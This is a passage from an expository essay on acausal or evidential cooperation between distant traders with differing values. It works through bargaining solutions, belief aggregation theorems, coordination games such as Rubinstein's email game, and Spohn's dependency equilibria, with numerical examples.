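The left side is what she expects to gain from the other types' cooperation. The right side is what she expects to lose because traders of her own type, who act as she does, now spend some of their resources on others. If she thinks her own type is common, she expects to gain little from other types and lose a lot from her own. In the example, the condition is $2(1-p)>p$, where $p$ is the probability she assigns to her own type, so she gains only if $p$ is below 2/3. The art trader with $p = 0.75$ would refuse. A trader who was certain that everyone shared her values could not benefit from any trade.

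Doubts about whether others cooperate have the same effect. Suppose a trader thinks the two types are equally common, but expects 90% of her own type to reason as she does and only 30% of the other type to do so. The relative weights are then 0.45 to 0.15, as if she believed 75% of the relevant traders shared her values. Treutlein shows we can treat such doubts as part of the beliefs about types.

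### The double decrease

How quickly do the gains shrink? Treutlein first considers traders who each have one unit of resources, where spending $s$ units on a type produces a utility of $\sqrt{s}$ for it. If a trader produces $x$ for her own type and $y$ for the other, then $x^2+y^2=1$. The two types are in mirror-image positions, so the Nash solution treats them alike and maximises

$$p\,x+(1-p)\,y.$$

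The best choice makes the ratio of $x$ to $y$ equal to the ratio of $p$ to $1-p$. Each type then expects $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ per trader, compared with $p$ if everyone is selfish. The proportional gain is

$$\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2}-1.$$

At $p=0.5$ this is 41%. At 0.75 it is 5.4%, and at 0.9 only 0.6%.

Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" in *Acausal trade*. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a trader's belief in the other type falls to a fifth of what it was. The other type also does less for her, with $y$ falling from 0.71 to 0.11, because it too has become more doubtful that her type exists. Together, these changes reduce what she expects to receive from it by a factor of about 32.

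The traders couldn't avoid this by agreeing to split their resources evenly. At $p=0.75$, an even split would give each type 0.71, less than the 0.75 it expects without trade. In the universes where everyone values art, resources spent on knowledge benefit nobody.

Armstrong also considers an imaginary deal that avoids the double decrease. Disembodied souls, one for each utility function, negotiate before the universe begins, and each cares about its own utility function even if no one ends up holding it. In the example, without trade, the soul that wants art would get 1 per trader if everyone valued art, 0 if everyone valued knowledge, and 0.5 in a mixed universe, for an average of 0.5. An even split gives it 0.71 in every case, a gain of 41% however strongly the types are correlated. But if utility functions count only when someone holds them, the double decrease returns. Armstrong adds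 that the decrease gets worse if agents join only when they can see a gain for themselves, because each one who stays out gives the rest less reason to contribute.

### Logarithmic returns

In Treutlein's second case, $s$ units produce a utility of $\log s$, and the first unit produces nothing. This follows Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where getting the gains from trade at all matters far more than getting a larger share of them. With $r$ units each, traders now spend a fraction $p$ on their own type and $1-p$ on the other, and each type expects

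$$p\log(pr)+(1-p)\log\big((1-p)r\big),$$

compared with $p\log r$ without trade. Trade requires $(1-p)r$ to exceed 1, since otherwise the other type's share wouldn't even cover the unproductive first unit. (Treutlein's text prints the no-trade condition in terms of $p$ and $1/r$ instead, but his formula for the gains implies this one.)

| Belief in own type | Share given, square root | Gain, square root | Share given, logarithm | Gain, 100 units | Gain, a billion units |
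|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

The percentages depend on where we put the zero of utility, but the contrast remains if we compare absolute gains. The gain at a belief of 0.9 is about 3% of the gain at 0.5 in the square-root case, and 18% in the logarithmic case with a billion units.

The difference comes from how quickly returns diminish. With a billion units, a trader who cuts the other type's share from 50% to 10% still gives it 100 million units, and the utility she produces for it falls only from 20.0 to 18.4. Almost all of the decrease in the gains therefore comes from her lower belief. With 100 units, the same cut reduces that utility from 3.9 to 2.3, so the smaller share also accounts for part of the decrease. In the square-root case, she cuts the share much further, to 1.2%,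 because large gifts reduce her own utility more relative to what they achieve.

A rare type can still do well. Suppose all traders think that 75% of traders value art and 25% value knowledge. With square-root returns, Treutlein's version of the Nash solution gives art traders a gain of about 23% and knowledge traders one of about 55%. Art traders still put their own share at 75%, but their gain is four times as large as before because knowledge traders now agree that art traders are common. Knowledge traders therefore expect many small gifts from art traders, and spend about 85% of their resources on art, up from 10%. Traders gain less when each type thinks it is more common than the other type thinks it is.

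### Whose beliefs set the weights?

In the square-root case with a belief of 0.75, an art trader weights art three times as heavily as knowledge, and a knowledge trader does the reverse, whereas Theorem 6 requires all traders to use the same weights.

They are still maximising a common sum, but it is a sum of *expected* utilities, $\sum_t\lambda_t EU_t$. If we collect the terms that a trader of type $t'$ controls, she should maximise

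$$\sum_t\lambda_t\,p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(a_{t'}).$$

A trader multiplies each type's weight by the probability that type assigns to traders like her existing. If knowledge traders doubt that art traders exist, the prospect of an art trader's help raises their expected utility only slightly. In mixed universes, this weighting gives each type 0.63 per trader, compared with 0.71 if everyone had used equal weights. The traders accept the lower amount because the weighting gives them more in universes where everyone is alike.

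Without a common prior, a trader seems to have to find out what all the others believe. She doesn't have to if the traders share a prior and each type's weight is proportional to its prior probability. Because $p(t)\,p(t'\mid t)=p(t')\,p(t\mid t')$, she can then weight every type by how common *she* thinks it is. All traders maximise the same objective, the total utility of everyone who exists, and each calculates the expected total from her own beliefs.

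### When the priors differ too

Treutlein isn't sure how much of this holds without a common prior, and says that dropping the assumption could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". Traders might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, for example about how readily evolution produces a concern for suffering. Even sharing all their observations wouldn't then resolve the disagreement.

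In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what Pareto optimality requires when two parties who jointly own a machine hold different beliefs. In his example, the machine is a robot that will find a cake. It can give the whole cake to either owner, here called Rose and Glen, which is worth 30 to whoever gets it, or give them half each, which is worth 20 to each. Rose is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Glen is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

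If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Rose when it sees red and to Glen when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this, but a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will not choose it. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If one weight is more than twice the other, it gives the same person the whole cake every time. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to the person with the larger weight, but the other person still expects less than 27.

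Critch's Theorem 8 shows which objective a Pareto optimal machine must follow. After seeing $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a],$$

where $P_i$ and $E_i$ are party $i$'s own probabilities and expectations. Each party's utility is judged by that party's beliefs, and weight shifts towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has seen. With equal starting weights, the robot that sees red gives Rose a weight of 0.9 and Glen 0.1. Giving Rose the cake then scores 27, splitting it 20, and giving it to Glen 3. If the parties disagreed in the same way about a second, independent observation and that came out red too, the weights would stand at 81 to 1. If they share all their beliefs, the ratio never moves, and Critch recovers Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

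The traders' rule has the same form as the robot's, with a trader's own situation in place of the robot's observation. But without a common prior, a trader can't use her own beliefs in place of those of the types she is helping. A trader in a red room should favour Rose's values even if the trader herself always expected to be in one.

### Why one set of beliefs can't serve everyone

Traders with different beliefs can't, in general, simplify the problem by settling on one utility function and one set of beliefs and all maximising the resulting expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They require a group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, its values only on its members' values, and its choices to be Pareto optimal. If the group also has to respect unanimous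 beliefs, its beliefs must be those of a single member, a "dictator".

For example, suppose Rose and Glen could replace their deal with a lottery that gives Rose the whole cake with probability $q$ and otherwise gives it to Glen, and that they agree on $q$. Rose thinks the deal gives her a 90% chance of the cake, so she prefers it to the lottery whenever $q$ is below 0.9. Glen prefers the deal whenever $q$ is above 0.1, so both prefer it when $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

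Suppose an arbiter with one utility function and one set of beliefs chooses for them. If he would rather Rose had the cake, he prefers the deal only if he thinks red is more likely than $q$. To prefer it for every $q$ up to 0.9, he must be at least as confident of red as Rose is. If he would rather Glen had the cake, he must be at least as confident of green as Glen is. If he doesn't mind who gets it, he is indifferent between the deal and the lottery, although both of them prefer the deal. In all three cases, averaging their beliefs fails to make him prefer the deal whenever they both do.

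*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) summarises a related theorem from Mongin (1995). If the group must obey the same axioms of rational choice as its members, then, under some technical conditions, respecting unanimous strict preferences makes one member a dictator over the group's beliefs or values. Stronger unanimity requirements lead to a contradiction.

### Spurious agreement

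Mongin thinks we should give up the requirement to respect every unanimous preference. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and would welcome that. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Their reasons contradict each other, and Mongin argues that this "spurious unanimity" gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge.

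*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both expect a gain of at least 0.1, so both want to fight. If they agreed that their chances were even, each would expect a loss of 2.

The same criticism applies to the robot's deal. Whatever the colour, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so they can't both be right to expect 27. Half a cake each would have given them a total of 40.

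Gilboa and colleagues would have the group follow a unanimous preference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs must be a weighted sum of their beliefs. This restores a single objective but ignores some preferences that everyone shares.

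Averaging beliefs is a serious problem for traders, because nobody can make them take part. In the square-root case with beliefs of 0.75, averaging the two types' beliefs would make everyone treat art and knowledge as equally common and split their resources evenly. By its own beliefs, each type would expect 0.71 from this, less than the 0.75 it expects from staying out. Critch similarly argues that parties who can't get a good enough deal will build separate machines. An outsider may dismiss their reasons, but he can't expect them to join a compromise that they think will harm them.

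This doesn't make spurious trades harmless. Suppose each trader can keep 1 for her own type or give 0.5 to the other, and each type believes 90% of traders belong to the other type. Each type then expects 0.45 per trader if everyone gives and only 0.1 if everyone keeps, so everyone gives. If the types are in fact equally common, each gets 0.25 but would have got 0.5 if everyone had kept. A common prior rules this out in a large population, because a trader's own type can't be evidence that her type is rare. Without a common prior, similar and equally confident traders could all lose by cooperating.

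Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates these cases. A trade passes if everyone involved wants it and would still want it if they all shared some single belief, which none of them needs to actually hold. A bet on the oil price between people with opposite forecasts fails. An investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder is far more optimistic than the investor, because both might still want it if they shared the investor's estimate.

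The trade fails when the gifts are worth 0.5. Art traders gain only if they make up less than a third of the population, and knowledge traders gain only if art traders make up more than two thirds. If the gifts were worth 3, both types would gain as long as art traders made up between a quarter and three quarters of the population, and the trade would pass.

With two types, a trade that both want always passes if each type thinks itself at least as common as the other type thinks it is. Art traders who want the trade at their own estimate of art's share would also want it at any lower share. Knowledge traders would want it at any share of art above their own estimate, so both types would want it at any share between the two estimates. All the trades in the table therefore pass. Disagreement reduces the gains from these trades, but the gains don't depend on anyone being wrong.

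### Averages that lose evidence

Averaging has another problem when beliefs differ because people have seen different evidence. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls. Two people each privately draw a ball, put it back, and estimate the probability that an even number of the two balls drawn are white. Suppose 10% of the balls in the urn are white. Someone who draws white will answer 10%, because the number of white balls drawn is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

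Even without such puzzles, the traders would have to agree on how to average their beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires a group to maximise expected utility and to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given two mild conditions, the group must then use a weighted sum of its members' values but a *geometric* average of their beliefs. If one person gives an event a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 70%, while the geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is 75%.

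Now suppose both traders learn something that is twice as likely if the event occurs as if it doesn't. With ordinary averages, the group arrives at 82% if it averages first and then revises, but 81% if it revises first. Geometric averaging gives 86% in either order. Separate traders have a reason to prefer geometric averaging, since they can't arrange to use the same order.

### What the traders still have in common

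If traders keep their own beliefs, they can still share the weights $\lambda_t$, but they no longer share a single utility function with a single set of beliefs. Each type's part of the sum is calculated using that type's beliefs. Two traders with identical options may therefore have to act differently because other types consider one of them more likely to exist than the other.

A trader therefore has to estimate how probable the others would consider someone in her position, as well as what they value. Critch's parties have this information, because he assumes that they know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and have already taken account of the disagreement. He calls the assumption critical, and warns that if one party has seen something the other hasn't, the other should treat its beliefs as evidence and learn from them. Unlike the traders, Rose and Glen can tell their robot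 what they believe before it encounters the cake.

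## Can the trade work when no trader knows the others' estimates?

Rose and Glen knew how their beliefs differed, but traders who never communicate don't know one another's estimates. The harm this does depends mainly on whether the value of one trader's action changes with what the others do.

### Why estimates can stay apart

A theorem proved in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement: if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

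*Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation* (Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld, 2017) gives an example equivalent to tossing two fair coins. One person sees only the first coin, the other sees only the second, and each estimates the probability that both landed heads. If the first coin shows tails and the second shows heads, the first person's answer is 0 and the second person's is 1/2. They share a prior and have reasoned correctly, but neither knows the other's answer, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. If the first person announces her answer, the second can infer that her coin shows tails, and he changes his answer to 0. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that people who keep announcing and revising their probabilities in this way end up agreeing.

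Traders can't announce anything, so each can work out what the others would conclude from any given evidence, but not which evidence they have. A common prior by itself also restricts their beliefs very little. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) considers people whose priors differ but who agree on which of finitely many possibilities have a probability above zero. Their beliefs, their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level could also have come from a common prior. A trader therefore couldn't tell from any finite number of these levels whether everyone shared a prior.

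### Separable utilities: no need to match

Suppose that utility functions are additively separable, and that the traders share a prior and a target rule, which would give them the weights if they knew all the facts. Let $\theta$ stand for those facts, such as how many traders hold each value system, and $\lambda_i(\theta)$ for the resulting weights. Nobody knows $\theta$. The total value of what the traders do is

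$$\sum_j\Big[\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta)\,u_{i,j}(a_j)\Big].$$

Each trader's action appears only in her own bracket, so the expected total is highest when each maximises the expected value of her bracket,

$$\sum_i E[\lambda_i\mid\text{her evidence}]\;u_{i,j}(a_j).$$

She uses the weights she expects to be correct, and it makes no difference to her choice which weights the others use. (If she is also unsure what the parties want, she takes the expectation of each weight multiplied by the corresponding utility.)

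The target rule has to fix the scale of the weights as well as their ratios, because averaging the same possible ratios on different scales can give different results. Suppose $L$, Bob's weight when Alice's is 1, is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, so its expected value is 2. A trader who instead sets Bob's weight to 1 and averages the two possible weights for Alice gets 0.533, which corresponds to an $L$ of 1.875.

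This is a simple case of team decision theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team share a goal, but they have different information and act separately. The team needs a decision rule for each member that specifies what she will do given what she observes. In general, the best rule for one member depends on the others' rules. But if the team's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each member's action, each member can find her own best rule alone. Traders want different things, but once they have all adopted the compromise objective, they face the same problem as a team. Treutlein similarly observes that selfish players with separable utilities can each pursue their own values where they live and ignore everyone else.

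### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Now suppose there are many traders with the same kind of frontier as Alice and Bob, so that producing $y$ for Bob's type takes $y^2/2$ from Alice's. Under the shared prior, the correct $L$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each trader makes her own estimate $x$, which equals the correct value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If everything follows a normal distribution, the weight she should expect is

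$$2+\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.6^2}\,(x-2)=2+0.2\,(x-2).$$

A trader whose estimate is 2.6 should therefore use a weight of 2.12, and one whose estimate is 1.5 should use 1.9. An error of $\delta$ in the weight reduces the compromise objective by $\delta^2/2$, so we can use this loss to compare the rule with others.

| What each trader does | Average loss per trader |
|---|---|
| Uses her own estimate as it stands | 0.18 |
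| Moves halfway from the prior mean to her estimate | 0.056 |
| Ignores her estimate and uses 2 | 0.045 |
| Moves a fifth of the way from the prior mean to her estimate | 0.036 |

The fourth rule does better than the third, even though everyone uses the same weight under the third rule and almost no two traders do under the fourth. The second rule would be correct if the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.3. Traders this overconfident about their estimates would do better to ignore the estimates.

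This is consistent with Treutlein's theorem that traders who use different weights miss a Pareto optimal outcome. Someone who knew all the estimates could average them, find the correct $L$ almost exactly, and do better than the fourth rule. But each trader has only her own evidence, and no rule for turning that evidence into a weight has a lower average loss than the fourth.

So traders who use weights of 2.12 and 1.9 may both be following the plan, applying the same rule to different evidence. In ECL, a trader's evidence about the others comes from her choice of rule, so an unusual estimate alone gives her no reason to suspect them of defecting. But if she shifts her weight by 0.3 to favour her own values, she should expect similar traders to favour theirs too, which would add 0.045 to the average loss, more than doubling it.

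### When one action affects the value of another

Suppose again that a theorem needs to be proved only once, and that either of two traders could prove it. The first proof adds 1 to the compromise objective. A trader's effort to prove it subtracts an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. Each trader knows her own amount but not the other's.

A trader who ignores the other will always write the proof, because it adds 1 and takes away less than 1. If both traders reason this way, they always produce two proofs, and the average result is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The gains disappear even though both traders have the right weights and know their own situations perfectly.

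The traders do better if each writes the proof only when the effort would subtract less than 0.5 from the result. At that threshold, a trader's proof has a 50% chance of being needed, so its expected value is 0.5, equal to the effort. At least one proof then exists 75% of the time, and the traders' combined expected effort is 0.25, so the average result is 0.5. If they knew each other's situations, the trader who needed less effort could always write the proof, and the average would be 0.67. To find the threshold, a trader has to know how likely the other is to write a proof, which didn't matter in the separable case.

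They could also get 0.5 on average by agreeing that trader 1 always writes the proof. But if each thinks she is trader 1, they duplicate the work and gain nothing on average. If each thinks she is trader 2, neither writes the proof. Oesterheld's warning that a perfect plan can be catastrophic if some people don't follow it applies to plans like this.

He expects such cases to be less common among distant traders than among neighbours, because actions in separate regions don't physically interfere. He also suspects that most people who care about distant regions have mostly separable values, although a concern for biodiversity may not be separable.

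### The email game

In the proof example, the traders want to avoid doing the same thing. When they need to act together, even excellent information about one another may not be enough. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the email game. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names the players Lizzi and Joanna.

In this game, with payoffs slightly simplified, each player can either play safe and get 0 or join a project. There is a 51% chance that conditions are bad, in which case anyone who joins loses 4. If conditions are good, players who join together get 2 each, but a player who joins alone loses 4. Joining is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure that conditions are good and the other player will join.

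Only Lizzi can see the conditions. If they are good, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many emails her own computer has sent.

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she plays safe.
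2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 51%, or they are good and the first email got lost, which had a probability of 4.9%. She is 91% sure that conditions are bad, so she plays safe.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one email, either that email got lost, which had a probability of 10%, or Joanna's confirmation did, which had a probability of 9%. So there is a 53% chance that Joanna's computer has sent nothing and that Joanna will play safe. Lizzi therefore plays safe too.
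4. If Joanna's computer has sent one email, there is likewise a 53% chance that this email got lost. Lizzi's computer has then sent only one, and by step 3 she plays safe. So Joanna does too.

The same reasoning applies to every higher number, so the players never join the project, even after a hundred confirmations. More reliable email wouldn't help. A reply can get lost only if the email it answers arrived, so when the exchange stops, a player's last email is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it.

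The players could do better without the confirmations. If Lizzi's computer sends a single email and Joanna's never replies, Lizzi is 90% sure that it arrived. Lizzi can then join whenever her computer has sent the email, and Joanna can join whenever hers has received it. When conditions are good, Lizzi's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

The result doesn't depend on the artificial way the computers exchange emails. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once.

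### Nearly common knowledge

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) proposed a measure of how close a fact comes to being common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone else does too, and so on. In the email game, a player can reasonably join only if good conditions are common p-belief with $p$ of at least 2/3. With a single email and no reply, good conditions are common p-belief at $p=0.9$ once the email arrives. With endless confirmations, they are never common p-belief for any $p$ of 1/2 or more.

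Coordination doesn't always require common knowledge. If each player strictly prefers to follow a joint plan when the others do, the players can still follow it despite some doubt about the payoffs, provided the payoffs are very likely to be common $p$-belief for a $p$ close enough to 1. Oyama notes that this holds even if the players have different priors (*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, 2015).

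Common p-belief also gives an approximate version of Aumann's theorem. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most $2(1-p)$. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowers the limit to $1-p$, or 10 percentage points at $p=0.9$, and gives an example that reaches it. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, finds that such results are quite robust when the priors are only nearly the same.

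This gives little reassurance to traders who don't communicate. A trader will rarely be 90% sure of another's exact estimate, let alone sure that the other is equally sure of hers. The limit rules out large disagreements that the traders almost know about, but they could still disagree widely without any of them noticing.

Better information affects agreement and coordination differently. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that learning more can make a fact less close to common p-belief, as the confirmations do in the email game. The limit on disagreement still applies if the estimates *would* be common p-belief after people ignored some of what they know. This doesn't hold for joint action, so a trader who studies the others more closely may make a joint plan harder to carry out.

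### Public and private information

Between separable problems and all-or-nothing ones are problems in which traders benefit from being close to one another as well as close to the correct answer. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed such cases in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person has some private information, and everyone also has the same public information. Let $r$ be the importance of being close to the average action, and $1-r$ the importance of being close to the correct one. The weight that each person should put on the public information is

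$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the precisions of the public and private information. Precision is 1 divided by the variance.

A shared prior can take the place of the public announcements that traders lack. In the earlier example, the prior's precision is 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1, and the precision of a trader's own estimate is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8.

| $r$ | Weight on the prior | What a trader uses if her estimate is 2.6 |
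|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 2.20 |
| 0 | 80% | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 2.01 |

At $r=0$, this is the separable case again. As $r$ rises, traders should rely less on evidence that only they have, even though it is as accurate as before. Morris and Shin derive the formula for people who each pursue their own payoff, but it also gives the best rule for a large team whose members lose $(1-r)$ times their squared distance from the correct action plus $r$ times their squared distance from the average action. The average loss is then the variance of the actions plus $(1-r)$ times the square of the shared error. A higher $r$ reduces the harm from shared errors but not from scattered ones, so the team does better by accepting more shared error to reduce the scatter.

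If its prior is badly wrong, such a team will be badly wrong too. If the correct $L$ is 2.6, the average trader uses only 2.01 at $r=0.9$.

A negative $r$ means that traders benefit from acting differently from one another. This is roughly true when a value system has diminishing returns on everyone's combined contributions, because scattered errors then partly cancel out. Those traders should give their own evidence more weight than in the separable case. So a trader needs to know whether traders benefit from acting alike or differently, not just that their actions interact.

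### Noisy Chicken

In the game of Chicken, each of two players wants the other to yield, but both do badly if neither yields. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses Chicken as an example of a game where players may fail to coordinate on a Pareto optimal outcome. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) simulates a "noisy" version in which two artificial agents share a rule but see slightly different payoffs.

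Each agent sees the payoffs with its own random error. By default, it then looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, where an equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither agent would gain by deviating alone. The direction of its error determines whether it picks the equilibrium in which agent 1 yields or the one in which agent 2 yields. A quarter of the time, each agent concludes that the other should yield, and they collide. Another quarter of the time, both yield. Smaller errors wouldn't help, because only their direction matters.

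In Clifton's remedy, the agents tell each other what payoffs they see, average the two reports, and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. An agent might slant its report in its own favour, so each agent refuses to use the average if the reports differ too much. Clifton set the limit by trial and error at eight times $\sigma$, which measures the size of the noise.

Clifton then treated the choice of how far to slant the reports as a game between the agents' designers, who could pick any of four levels from 0 to $\sigma$. In 1,000 runs with $\sigma=0.5$, this game had a single equilibrium. But an agent must sometimes refuse a report to discourage lying, so he expects some attempts to agree on a common model to fail even when both agents behave as intended.

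Traders who can't exchange reports could avoid a collision by ignoring their own estimates of the payoffs and relying on a fact that both know. For instance, the one with more resources could yield. This works only if both choose the same fact and draw the same conclusion from it.

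## Do separate reasoners arrive at the same procedure?

Traders follow the same procedure if they get from evidence to weights in the same way. They can still end up with different weights. For example, traders who shrink their own noisy estimates towards a shared prior can get weights of 2.12 and 1.9. Traders can also get the same weights from different procedures. For Alice and Bob, the Nash solution and one version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both give an $L$ of about 1.92. But the two rules can divide a surplus differently when two of three players share the same values, so traders whose weights agree in one case may disagree in another.

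Since traders have different evidence and do better if they use it, they need to agree on a procedure. The argument for expecting this agreement has four steps:

1. Traders differ in their values, resources and evidence, so their actions should differ, and often their weights should too.
2. They still share a more general problem, which is to find the procedure that would produce the largest gains if every trader followed it.
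3. Traders who reason alike about the same problem will probably reach the same answer.
4. A trader who adopts a procedure because it solves the general problem therefore has evidence that others adopt it too. Each then applies it to her own situation.

Lukas Gloor defends the second step in CLR's post on cooperation heuristics. He argues that whether two traders' situations are similar enough depends on how abstractly they think about their decisions. Two traders could follow the same procedure even if it leads one to relieve suffering and the other to make art.

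However, a more abstract procedure leaves more undecided. Nearly every trader faces the problem of what would be best if everyone did it, but "do whatever would be best if everyone did it" doesn't specify the scale of utilities or the disagreement point. "Maximise the product of the gains, with each type's prior probability as its exponent" settles much more, but an equally careful trader could easily choose something else. The second step is also partly circular. To find the procedure with the largest gains, a trader has to compare gains across value systems, and how to do that is one of the things the procedure was supposed to specify.

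In the third step, Treutlein expects that if a trader looks for plausible axioms, others will too, and they will find the same ones. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility and offers no game-theoretic analysis to support it. He also doubts that a trader can work out what each possible choice would indicate about the others before she chooses. The others are trying to work out the same thing about her, so she has to make some choices while she forms her beliefs.

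### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best response to fixed probabilities for what the others do. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, lets those probabilities depend on the player's own action. Suppose one player can choose actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the other $b_1, b_2, \dots$. A joint probability distribution over their actions is a dependency equilibrium if every action $a_i$ with a positive probability satisfies

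$$\sum_k p(b_k\mid a_i)\,u(a_i,b_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p(b_k\mid a_j)\,u(a_j,b_k)\quad\text{for every alternative } a_j,$$

and the same holds for the other player.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose they believe the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
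| **Player cooperates** | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| **Player defects** | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If a player cooperates, there is a 75% chance that the other does too, so her expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, the chance that the other cooperates is 25%, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither action is better, so this is an equilibrium. It belongs to a family of equilibria in which each player's expected payoff ranges from 1, when both certainly defect, to 2, when both certainly cooperate.

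If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other player cooperates *given* that one defects is undefined. Spohn therefore adjusts the definition to treat certainty as the limit of a series of beliefs in which every action has a positive probability. For instance, the probability that both players cooperate might be 99%, then 99.9%, and so on, with both defecting otherwise. Throughout the series, a player expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

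Spohn argues that such beliefs don't require either player's choice to cause the other's, because a correlation can come from a common cause, in this case whatever put the two players in their states of mind. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a later paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, also assume that neither choice causes the other, and drop only the assumption that the choices are probabilistically independent. Distant traders have no shared history to act as a common cause. Treutlein suggests that their choices may depend on each other logically, because they reason in similar ways.

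### Almost any compromise can be an equilibrium

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Spohn proved one for dependency equilibria in two-player games. Treutlein extends it to any number of players who know only their own types and can choose from a continuous range of actions. A plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type expects at least as much from it as from an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

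The proof constructs beliefs under which no player expects to gain by departing from the plan. Suppose each player is almost certain that everyone will follow the plan, and otherwise expects everyone to play the Nash equilibrium. A player who considers departing then treats her own departure as evidence that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium. In that case she can get at most her Nash equilibrium payoff, which is no higher than her payoff from the plan.

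When utilities are additively separable, everyone pursues their own values in the Nash equilibrium. For Alice and Bob, this gives payoffs of 10 and 3.16, so the theorem covers every outcome that gives Alice at least 10 and Bob at least 3.16. These include the Nash solution, the outcomes of every other shared $L$ between about 1.58 and 2.24, and the wasteful outcome in which Alice uses a weight of 1 and Bob uses 3, which gives Alice 10 and Bob 4. Variance normalisation at an $L$ of 2.5 does not qualify under any beliefs, because it gives Alice only 8.75 and she can always secure 10 by keeping her resources.

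Some dependency equilibria are even worse than having no compromise. Spohn describes two people who want to go to the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from meeting at her favourite, 1 from meeting at the other concert and nothing from going alone. In one equilibrium, there is a two-thirds chance that each goes to her own favourite and a one-third chance that each goes to the other's favourite, so they never meet. Each believes that the other will be elsewhere whatever she does, so neither sees a reason to change her mind.

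The range of dependency equilibria grows quickly with the size of the game. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) gives a formula for the dimension of the set they lie in, for games without special coincidences among the payoffs. In these games, Nash equilibria are isolated points, but dependency equilibria lie on a curve for two players with two options each, in a four-dimensional set for three such players, and in a 1,013-dimensional set for ten.

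Correlation between the players' actions is still necessary. Treutlein proves that if they are independent throughout the series of beliefs, only Nash equilibria remain, which in the separable case means no trade. A trader's choice then doesn't change what she expects others to do, so she has no reason to use her resources for anyone else's values.

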